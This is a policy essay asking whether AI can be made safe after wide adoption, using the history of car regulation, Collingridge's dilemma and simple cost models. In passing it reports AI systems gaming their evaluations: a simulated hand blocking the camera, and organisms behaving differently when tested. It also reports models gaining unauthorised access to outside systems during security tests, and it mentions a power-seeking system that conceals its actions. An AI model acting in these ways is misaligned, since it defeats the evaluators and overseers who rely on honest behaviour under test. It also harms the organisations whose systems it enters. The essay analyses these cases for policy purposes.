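# Can AI be made safe after mass adoption, as cars were?

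## What it means to add safety after mass use

Carmakers sold millions of cars over several decades before national law required them to meet crash standards. Seat belts and airbags also came after cars were in wide use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are already in general use, and many of the rules for them are coming afterwards. Some people who work on AI governance (the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep AI from doing harm) expect this to turn out roughly as it did with cars. Others think AI changes too fast, spreads too widely or is too hard to inspect for that to work, or that it could do harm that no later rule would repair.

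### The car path and the tools of government

The car path is the order in which safety came to the automobile. A company starts selling a product under few rules, and the product spreads until ordinary life depends on it. Deaths and injuries mount publicly, though for a time people blame careless users. An outcry follows. In the United States, Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* did much to shift the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the industry had blamed crashes on reckless individual drivers, and how Nader recast them as a problem for which carmakers, among others, were responsible. A legislature responds to the outcry by founding an agency, which writes standards for new products and presses makers to recall products already sold when a defect turns up. Retrofitting means adding a safeguard in this way, to a product or to the rules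 around it, once the product is in wide use.

A government has four main tools for making a product safer, and most people have met all of them:

- Rules in advance are duties that a maker must meet before it sells or releases anything. A drug company has to test a new medicine and win a regulator's approval before a pharmacy can stock it.
- A standard lays down what every unit must have or do, like the child-resistant cap on a bottle of painkillers.
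- A recall is the repair or withdrawal of products already sold, by the maker's choice or on a regulator's order. A garage replaces a faulty airbag and the carmaker pays.
- Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and courts enforce it. Someone whose pressure cooker bursts can sue the manufacturer.

The effect of adding safety late depends on the tool used. A late standard usually protects people who buy the next model and does nothing for cars already on the road. Liability compensates the injured and may make manufacturers more careful in future. Only a recall reaches the cars people already own, and it depends heavily on the manufacturer's cooperation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, but manufacturers begin most recalls themselves. Of 1,039 recalls in 2016, manufacturers issued 947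 based on their own findings and 92 under the agency's influence, according to *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019).

### Models, weights and agents

A recall could mean different things for AI depending on where the AI runs. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Engineers have difficulty telling from a model's design or parameters what it will do and why, a problem called opacity.

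A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's may be ordinary today. It can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers and answers requests that users send there, so the developer can change it or withdraw it for everyone at once. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. Its developer may not know who has copies and cannot recall them.

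An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for operating a computer). When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person has to act on it before it does any harm. An agent can act by itself, so a person may not get the chance to catch a mistake before it does damage.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the problem with acting late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what they should change. By the time they know the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

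Collingridge used the car as an example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, it would have been easy to change the design of cars and the way people used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Seventy years later, anyone could list the problems, but they had become very hard to remove. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a political obstacle as well, since by the time the harm is clear, firms and users have a stake in keeping things as they are.

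Scholars of AI policy have adopted the dilemma largely unchanged. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. The paper cites generative AI, many of whose risks became known only after wide deployment.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not claim the dilemma was insurmountable. He thought prediction would mostly fail, so he focused on keeping technologies easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can undo at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on any one.

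Croy objects, with good reason, that keeping a technology correctable costs money and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the foresight that he said was unavailable. Croy thinks this problem can be solved because ignorance comes in degrees. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of the petrol car.

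The historical record supports something like this middle position. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but less disabling than its starkest statements suggest. Regulation usually came late, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But control caught up, mostly where the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose chemistry is known. Control was harder when the mechanism of harm was a new discovery, when the danger depended on how people chose to use a very general capability, or when a single name covered a loose set of techniques. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group. It predates today's chatbots, and "AI" is probably a less vague target now that lawmakers can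 name a particular model and its developer. The point about general capabilities holds up better, since chatbots are among the most general products there are.

Kroll and colleagues argue from the study of past disasters that organisations often knew about the hazard and did nothing, whereas the dilemma treats early ignorance as the obstacle. They open with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that the seal could fail. Kroll and colleagues also deny that AI is too novel for ordinary safety science. If they are right, some of the delay in making a technology safe is not caused by a lack of knowledge, and a determined government could shorten it. Regulatory lag, the time between a harm becoming known and a binding rule against it taking effect, measures that part of the delay.

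### Two uses of the car comparison

People who compare AI with cars can mean two quite different things, and the advice that follows is nearly opposite.

Some people who compare AI to cars have today's car regulation in mind. A new model has to meet safety standards before it is sold, drivers need licences, and defects lead to recalls. Doing the same for AI would mean imposing many requirements before release. Others have the history of cars in mind, and would let people use AI, see what goes wrong, and then legislate. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, made a similar argument at a World Economic Forum panel in May 2023. *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he compared AI's dangers with those of the combustion engine. He also said that AI "clearly" needs regulation but that lawmakers should wait for "real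 harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023).

The two meanings are easy to confuse. In a blog post covered in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), Gates wrote "We didn't ban cars" and pointed out that society instead adopted speed limits, safety standards and licensing. These are all part of present-day regulation, but the reassurance comes from the idea that they arrived in time. Cars did come into mass use before they were made safer, but that does not show the order was a good one. A great many people died before the standards existed, and an earlier start might have saved some of them.

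### The strong claim and the weak claim

Doubts about the car path come in two strengths, and an argument against one of them may leave the other untouched.

The strong claim is that some harms from AI would be irreversible, meaning that no later rule, repair or payment could undo them. Road deaths are irreversible too, but society could bear them because each crash was small, so the country could keep counting crashes and learning from them. The strong claim concerns harms so large, or so quick to spread, that there would be no chance to learn this way. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes how this might happen. In a tightly connected system a failure can cascade, so an early intervention based on thin information could have prevented the damage, while a later one based on good information no longer works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is optimistic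 about late control but sets a similar condition, counting it as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

The weak claim is that safety can be retrofitted to AI, but not with the delay that people tolerated for cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument using the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and 25 years later a Washington Post poll found that 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear one. NHTSA estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades, which gives some idea of how many lives were lost to slow adoption. The California report judges that AI changes many times faster than cars did and that society has only a fraction of the time. It also notes that a belt does not interfere with a car's purpose. The comparison therefore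 makes retrofitting look easier than it is for AI, because a safeguard that stops a general-purpose model from answering certain questions takes away something some users want.

Anyone can check the weak claim by comparing regulatory lag with the pace at which the product changes. The strong claim is harder to test because it concerns an event that has not happened yet, so even a long run of successful retrofits would not refute it.

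### Five conditions for a late fix

A late safety fix depends on five conditions. Three come from Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision: mistakes are discovered quickly, do little damage, and are cheap to repair. The speed of AI development and its opacity add two more.

- The harm is visible. People notice it soon after it begins and can trace it to the product. A crash leaves a wreck at the roadside. Smog was another matter, and cars had been producing it for years before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced it to their exhausts in the 1950s.
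- The harm is bounded. Each failure hurts a limited number of people, and the damage does not go on spreading while lawmakers deliberate.
- The product changes slowly. A rule can take years to write, and on the day it takes effect it still has to fit the thing on sale.
- Someone can repair the units in use. Carmakers do this through recalls, and the developer of a hosted model can do it faster than any garage. For an open-weight model, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to download it.
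- Outsiders can inspect the product. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out, because engineers understand the forces involved. With an AI model nobody knows which variables govern the output. It can pass a test and still behave unsafely in daily use, and there is no reliable way to say how large that risk is.

A product can fail one of these conditions and still be made safe later. If regulators cannot inspect a model, they may be able to monitor what it does in use and act on that. If it changes quickly, they can regulate its results rather than its design. These approaches are worse and probably allow more harm in the meantime, but they can work.

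If the second condition isn't met, nothing done later can make up for it. People who have managed the risk of rare, very large disasters well have generally taken precautions first. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives civilian nuclear power as its leading example. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a catastrophe with much confidence, so they built many layers of backup into the plants. It helped that there were few plants, that technically competent organisations ran them, and that almost everyone agreed on the need for strict control.

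## The arguments for and against letting AI follow the car

### The case against waiting

In a 2017 radio interview that Public Radio International wrote up, MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued against making AI safe the way cars were made safe. He said people are used to staying ahead of their inventions by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and then the fire extinguisher. They invented cars, "screwed up a bunch of times", and came up with the seat belt and the airbag. He called learning from mistakes "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons and superhuman AI, because people would probably get only one chance. He wanted researchers to work out how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone built it. He did not want to stop the technology and did not think anyone could.

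Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had a similar worry. In July 2017 he told US state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act first, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017). He said AI put civilisation at risk, which car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had never done. He also said AI companies would not slow down by themselves, because shareholders in any company that paused would ask why a competitor was moving faster. A regulator therefore had to slow them all down at once.

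Musk returned to cars on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018. He said carmakers had fought seat belt rules for years although the numbers were obvious, and many people died before regulators required seat belts. Indie Auto's *Elon Musk’s infamous interview* quotes his conclusion that regulators could not take ten years to act once AI became dangerous. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports a separate, undated conversation with Rogan, in which Musk asked for an AI agency like those that regulate aviation and medicines in the United States. He admitted that companies sometimes capture the government agency that oversees them, so that it serves their interests, but he thought this was more likely to happen to an industry body.

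*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees with Musk about the timescale, noting that the US government didn't require seat belts in all new American cars until 1968, after nearly a decade of fact-finding and industry opposition. It also identifies two differences between seat belts and AI. A country can enforce a seat belt law within its borders, but software crosses them. Drivers can also greatly reduce their own risk by buckling up, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

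The California report uses a computer worm as its example of reach. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a small program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers kept dealing with incidents one at a time. By the time the internet was a commercial network, the flaws were very hard to remove.

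The California report also concludes from seat belts that a technology can thrive under regulation if the rules have a specific purpose and leave the product able to do its job. Belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones, or make cars unaffordable. This is a reason to regulate AI early rather than wait, since it suggests that people who feared the cost of early rules for cars were wrong.

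Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has moved from supporting disclosure laws to asking for stricter regulation. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". He compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an agency that could require tests and audits, and block or reverse the release of a model that failed them.

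Amodei is comparing AI to cars as governments regulate them now. He wants to move quickly for the same reason as Musk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him contrasting AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly". The investor David Sacks has mocked the plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei told his critics that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down. The record on seat belts supports him on this point, though requiring one well-chosen device demands much less than licensing every frontier model.

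### Four premises and one that nobody states

These writers give different reasons for the same advice. Put together, the reasons come to four premises:

1. Speed: AI, and the harm it does, changes faster than a government can write and enforce a rule.
2. Scale: one model reaches so many people and computer systems that a single fault does damage in many places before anyone can respond.
3. Opacity: nobody can reliably tell, by inspecting or testing a model, what it will do in use.
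4. Irreversibility: at least one harm that AI might plausibly do is both irreversible and too large for a society to bear.

The conclusion is that a society which waits for visible harm before it writes rules will act too late.

The conclusion can stand even if some of these claims are false. Irreversibility is almost enough on its own to support it. Waiting for a harm that is irreparable and likely enough to matter is a mistake, even when the technology develops slowly and anyone can inspect it. Speed and scale together support only the weak claim that safety can come late, but not as late as it did with cars.

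Tegmark's argument rests almost entirely on irreversibility, so it would hold even if superhuman AI took another century to arrive. Musk relies on irreversibility too, but his remark about ten years being too long also assumes that AI is advancing quickly. The California report's case for acting early depends mainly on that speed and partly on the scale of the harm. The report mentions irreversible harm only as a possibility on which experts disagree, so its case would still hold if that possibility turned out to be remote. Amodei's argument depends on both rapid progress and large-scale harm. His comparison with cars and drugs implies damage that a country survives and can learn from, and he limits it to "the current stage" of AI's development. If he came to think nuclear weapons were the better comparison, his argument would resemble Tegmark's.

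All of them also assume that rules written early would do some good. The summer of 2017 is a fair test of that assumption. A legislature that took Musk's advice then would have been writing rules five years before ChatGPT appeared. One scenario he gave the governors was an AI that uses hacking and disinformation to start a war and push up the value of defence shares. It is hard to see what useful statute would have followed from that. Collingridge's dilemma applies to early regulators as much as to late ones. In a passage that the California report quotes, an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that measures taken on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, though it also sees danger in waiting.

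Opacity is usually an argument against the car path, because a regulator cannot order the repair of a defect it cannot see. But someone who cannot tell what a model will do after its release cannot certify it before release either. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa 2023) makes this point against proposals like those Amodei later made. In one of its examples, a programmer trained a system to classify images and it scored very well, but he then found that it was telling the images apart by how long they took to load from two different databases. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. In a third, a researcher measured each simulated organism in a separate test environment in order to remove those that replicated faster, but the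 organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

Korzekwa's second objection is that AI may cause harm before there is any product. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on a public road, so checking the car before it leaves the factory is early enough. An AI system with internet access could do damage while its developer is still testing it. This was speculative when Korzekwa wrote it in 2023, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Korzekwa still thinks product-style rules may be useful alongside others, but an approval step just before release would not have prevented these incidents, so a regulator would also need some authority over development.

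### Replies about speed and scale

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest answer to the speed premise in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, since both changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They treat inventing AI methods, building products and getting people and organisations to adopt those products as separate stages. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption stays slow, because a hospital or a bank has to reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators before it can hand much over to a machine. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In their view, AI's harms arise largely when it is used, so legislatures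 have to keep pace with adoption rather than with laboratory research.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They would put many of the defences downstream of the model. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They oppose policies that keep powerful models in a few hands because they think this creates single points of failure. They still favour measures that produce evidence early, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In practice, this puts them closer to the California report than the two titles suggest.

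Their distinction is sound, and people who cite benchmark scores as a measure of danger often ignore it. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on widespread adoption. A hospital's purchasing department slows the use of AI in medicine, but it does not slow a criminal who uses a capable model to attack the hospital's network, or an agent that breaks into a system without authorisation. The risk of such harms depends on how fast attackers and their tools improve compared with defenders, and adoption figures are a poor measure of that.

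Bill Gates's reply, that rules caught up with the car, also concerns speed. In the blog post that Pringle covers, he adds that AI can help counter its own misuse, a reason for confidence with no counterpart in the history of cars. AI produces deepfakes (realistic but false images and videos), and Intel has built a detector for them. Attackers will use AI to break into computers, and security teams can use it to protect them. Gates opposed a pause in development partly for this reason, since criminals would not join it.

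Self-policing could shorten the delay between a harm and its remedy, provided that detection keeps pace with forgery. That is not guaranteed, and a detector also has to be in use where the fake appears. Gates's other historical comparison does not fit the car path. He credits the nuclear non-proliferation regime, despite its faults, with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared. Governments built that regime to prevent a war too destructive to learn from, which is Tegmark's approach rather than the carmakers'.

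Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he would not trade wide access for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good with AI than bad. He expects the bad things to happen "as society figures out the resilience" (Common Dreams, *'Freaking Insane'*, 2026). His position is close to the car path, in which even a great many separate harms do not justify holding back a product whose benefits are larger.

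But Altman says nobody should accept "catastrophic risks". He advises accepting risks that are bounded and that "we understand". He thus accepts the irreversibility premise and exempts catastrophic risks from his argument. OpenAI's lobbying fits this position. In August 2026 the company backed a California law that requires developers to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risk and to report any loss of control over a model. It also asked the state to go further and cover the monitoring of models during development.

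Most of the public reaction was anger, but the pollster Adam Carlson, one of several critics quoted by Common Dreams, objected more precisely that Altman had not said which bad things he meant. The omission matters because "bounded" could cover anything from a stolen password to a week without electricity, and the people who suffer a hack or a scam are often not the ones who enjoy the benefits. Someone also has to sort the bounded risks from the catastrophic ones before a model is released, which can't be done with confidence if models are too opaque for anyone to reliably say what they will do. At present, the company that wants to release the model does much of this sorting.

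### Replies about opacity and irreversibility

In a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, the computer scientist, then at Meta, responded to the problem of AI's opacity by comparing AI to turbojets. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but very few people have the expertise to design a reliable one. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine-tuning. He thinks AI is in a similar position, except that engineers cannot start on the hardest part because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet. When they have one, he expects them to build in fixed objectives and prevent the system from producing any output that violates those objectives. He compares writing them to writing laws for people.

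TIME's editors added a note to this passage saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. LeCun could reply that flying was worth it. The difficulty for the car path is that each crash was limited to one aircraft and left wreckage for investigators to study, while the rest of the fleet could keep flying or wait on the ground. LeCun's comparison also assumes precaution, since he ridicules the idea that anyone would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it first. In aviation a regulator enforces that precaution, but he seems to assume that AI developers will take it unprompted, which Musk denied when he described the pressure from shareholders.

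LeCun has been blunter about irreversibility, in a Facebook post reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He compares a robot that takes over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, no seat belts and no brakes. He argues that it would take many stupid mistakes at once, so it is extremely unlikely, and in any case decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran an institute for research on AI risk, replied that the worry was about competent systems with badly specified goals, and that nobody had predicted the malevolent machine LeCun was arguing against. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that a system optimising some variables will often push others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Even without malice, such a system could have an irreversible effect on humanity if it is capable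 and well connected.

Russell's point counters the claim that only absurd negligence could produce a disaster, but it does not show that a disaster is likely or that it would come without smaller failures first. If badly specified goals cause minor, visible trouble in weak systems, people can learn from it much as LeCun expects. The disagreement is about whether those lessons apply to strong systems.

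Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is too novel for ordinary safety science, and they offer another answer to the argument about opacity. Safety science studies the machine together with the people who run it, their incentives and their procedures. It has found that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. When Boeing put a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Investigators can understand a failure like this without any theory of what happens inside a neural network.

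Their AI example is similar. A program that selected patients for extra medical care used past spending as a proxy for how ill each person was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same condition, so the program consistently underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. The fault was in the choice of proxy, which someone could have questioned without examining the model's inner workings.

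This is a good argument against treating opacity as an excuse, at least when an identifiable organisation runs the system, but it gives much less support to letting AI follow the car. Kroll and colleagues want developers to act on known hazards before anyone dies, and they cite the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood" as a description of what usually goes wrong. Their approach also counts against relying on tests of the model alone, which would examine a component and miss the organisation around it. They reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems because, in their view, it draws attention away from real ones. That may be a reasonable way for a field to use its time, but it leaves the irreversibility premise unanswered.

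### The economics of waiting

Economists have studied a general form of this problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of wild land that could be developed now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the wilderness will be worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that simply choosing the option with the larger expected benefit is biased towards development, because it ignores the benefit of keeping the choice open until the owner knows more. Economists call that benefit quasi-option value, and they call the resulting tilt towards reversible decisions the irreversibility effect. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes should hold back somewhat.

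Both sides can claim this result for AI, depending on which decision they think is permanent. Publishing a model's weights resembles developing the land because nobody can recall them, while a testing rule resembles preservation because a legislature can repeal it. But rules can have lasting effects too. Agencies rarely close, and firms that have paid for compliance may lobby to keep out newcomers that have not. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have found is also an irreversible loss, and Altman's warning about shutting people out of the benefits applies here. The result favours caution about AI only to the extent that releasing a model is harder to undo than restraining it. That seems true of open weights but is much less clear for a hosted chatbot.

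Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology can be disastrously misused, but each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that it can't. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

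Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from misuse is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This contradicts the common argument that rapid progress means restraint gives up too much. A more powerful technology does more damage if it proves dangerous. Most of its benefit also lies in the future, when society will know more about the danger, so a slow start loses comparatively little. Without intervention, firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A uniform rule or tax helps but is generally not enough, since some sectors are riskier than others and should wait longer.

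The model does not imply that AI should be banned. Its most striking result depends on the assumption that damage rises in step with productivity, which the history of technology does not guarantee. The model's assumption about learning may also be too favorable to AI. A year with little harm is reassuring if next year's technology is the same but more widely used. Next year's frontier AI systems may be different, though, and a good safety record for the old systems would then be weak evidence about the new ones.

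### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose that setting rules in advance costs 50 in total, including the benefits people miss because of the rules, and that the rules prevent all the harm. The alternative is to wait five years. Suppose, in favor of waiting, that the harm then ends at no further cost.

If the harm stays at 5 a year, waiting five years does 25 in harm, which is half the cost of the rules. If the harm starts at 5 and doubles every year, the total is 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 155. A 1% chance of a loss of 10,000 over the five years adds an expected loss (its probability times its size) of 100 in either case.

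| Policy (all numbers invented) | Ordinary harm only | With a 1% chance of losing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at once | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, harm steady | 25 | 125 |
| Wait, harm doubling | 155 | 255 |

Gates and Altman can be right about ordinary harm if it stays steady. Either fast growth in that harm or a rare loss would be enough to make them wrong.

The best argument for the car path, and a strong one, is that a government can watch the evidence while it waits and bring in rules if harm is growing. Suppose that steady and doubling harm are equally likely, and that one year of experience shows which is happening. The harm in that year is 5. If the harm is steady, the government keeps waiting and loses 25 in total over five years. If it is doubling, the government brings in the rules, which cost 50, and loses 55 in total. The average loss is 40, compared with 50 for bringing in the rules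 at once and an average of 90 for waiting five years regardless of the evidence.

The rare loss removes the advantage of watching first. If the 1% chance is spread evenly over the five years, the year of watching brings 5 in ordinary harm plus 20 in expected loss. The expected loss over the remaining years is 80, so the government will want the rules whichever pattern it sees, and waiting raises its total from 50 to 75. Watching first makes sense only when what people might see would change what they do, and when they can withstand what happens in the meantime.

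### The facts that would settle it

Each dispute between these writers corresponds to a number in the example. Without the rare loss, waiting and acting come out equal when harm grows by about 35% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption bears directly on how fast harm grows, as does any evidence about crimes and intrusions that do not depend on adoption. A count of actual harm over several years would help establish the growth rate, which chatbot user numbers and test scores do not settle. Hardly anyone can produce that count without the incident reporting that both the California report and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

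The chance of irreversible loss matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Even with steady harm, waiting is the worse choice in the example once the chance of losing 10,000 exceeds one in 400. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have too little foundation to guide policy, and they are right that a figure of 1% in an argument like this is usually a guess. But anyone who recommends waiting is also guessing, in their case that the figure is very low. Whether a catastrophe would come with warnings is easier to investigate. If small failures reliably precede large ones, people can watch for them and then act, much as they did with cars. Korzekwa doubts there would be such warnings, because a system able to seek power and hide what it is doing might appear with little notice.

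The third disputed number is how much harm early rules would prevent, and here sceptics of regulation have a stronger case than the one they usually make. The example assumed that the rules prevent all of it. If waiting would cost *W*, and early rules cost *C* and prevent only a share *e* of the harm, they are worthwhile only when *e* × *W* is greater than *C*. Counting both the steady harm and the rare loss, *W* is 125 and *C* is 50, so the rules must prevent more than 40% of the expected harm. If tests before release cannot detect the behaviour that would cause the catastrophe, an FAA for AI might fall short of that and still look reassuring. Amodei's proposal therefore depends at least as much on progress in testing as on Congress.

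Altman and Amodei agree more than their public quarrel suggests. Both run companies that sell frontier models, and both say that nobody should accept a catastrophe for the sake of AI's benefits. They disagree about how many lesser harms are tolerable and whether a regulator should be able to stop a release when a company believes its model is safe enough to release.

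## How cars were made safer, and what the rules missed

Governments began to regulate driving while cars were still rare. They set speed limits, registered vehicles and licensed drivers, and from 1916 American courts made carmakers pay for some defects. But safety rules for the car itself mostly came after mass adoption. Until the late 1960s, no national law in the United States set a standard for how well a car had to protect people in a crash, and by then Americans owned more than 70 million cars.

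### The red flag law and other early rules

Britain's first speed limits for motor vehicles are older than the car. In 1861 Parliament limited steam traction engines, which mostly worked on farms, to 10 mph in open country and 5 mph in towns. An 1865 Act cut the limits to 4 and 2 mph. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and help people whose horses were frightened. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* then freed most vehicles under three tons from these rules.

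The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the red flag law. A post on the blog Crooked Timber objects that the law was a response to traction engines and no longer required a flag by the time Karl Benz built his first petrol car. England had a few dozen cars at most by 1896. Andreessen's comparison has some basis, since the 4 mph limit and the requirement for someone to walk ahead did apply to those few cars. But the law was written without cars in mind, and Parliament corrected it within a year or two of the first cars reaching British roads.

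American states began regulating cars almost as early. In 1901, Connecticut set speed limits of 12 mph in towns and 15 mph elsewhere, and New York began registering cars. Massachusetts and Missouri required drivers' licences from 1903. Many early licences showed only that the driver had paid a fee.

The next change was in liability law. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed and he was thrown from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier, but a reasonable inspection would have found the flaw. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and under the usual rule a buyer could sue only the party he had a contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone likely to use its product, if careless manufacture would make that product dangerous. Other states gradually adopted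 the rule.

Liability law covered defective parts, such as bad wheels, much better than bad designs, so for half a century after *MacPherson* it gave carmakers little reason to consider how a steering column could injure a driver's chest in a crash. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a carmaker had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in, because crashing was not a car's intended purpose. Another federal appeals court rejected that reasoning two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*.

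A right to sue is also of little use against a driver with no money. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory from 1927, and Britain did so in its Road Traffic Act of 1930. The British Act imposed several other new duties, including fitness requirements for drivers (Grace's Guide, *1930 Road Traffic Act*), but it abolished the speed limit for private cars.

### Britain without a speed limit

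Britain's 20 mph speed limit dated from 1903. Drivers ignored it so widely that the Automobile Association began by warning them of police speed traps, according to the road history *To the Limit*. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* reports that Herbert Morrison, the transport minister, argued that legislators who all broke the limit should not enforce it. After the limit ended in January 1931, police had to rely on offences such as careless and reckless driving. A 30 mph limit took effect in built-up areas in March 1935.

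| Year | Road deaths in Great Britain | Limit for private cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 6,696 | 20 mph |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph |
| 1931 | 6,691 | None |
| 1932 | 6,651 | None |
| 1933 | 7,188 | None |
| 1934 | 7,323 | None |
| 1935 | About 6,500 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |

The figures up to 1931 come from Hansard (1932), the record of debates in Parliament, and those for 1932 to 1934 from Hansard (1935). The last row uses the fall of 822 deaths reported in the Ashburton Guardian's *Road Deaths* (1936).

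Deaths fell by 8% in the first year without a limit, and motorists claimed vindication in magazines such as Motor Sport (*Speed Limits*). A junior transport minister told MPs that nobody could conclude anything from these numbers, because 1930 had been an unusually bad year (Hansard, 1934). There were also 3% fewer vehicles on the road in 1931. The minister was probably right, since abolishing a limit changes little when hardly anyone obeys it.

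The later rise in deaths is also weak evidence against abolition. Nearly three-quarters of the increase between 1932 and 1934 was among cyclists, whose deaths rose from 1,046 to 1,536, while pedestrian deaths rose by only 4%. Cyclist deaths may have risen because more people were cycling.

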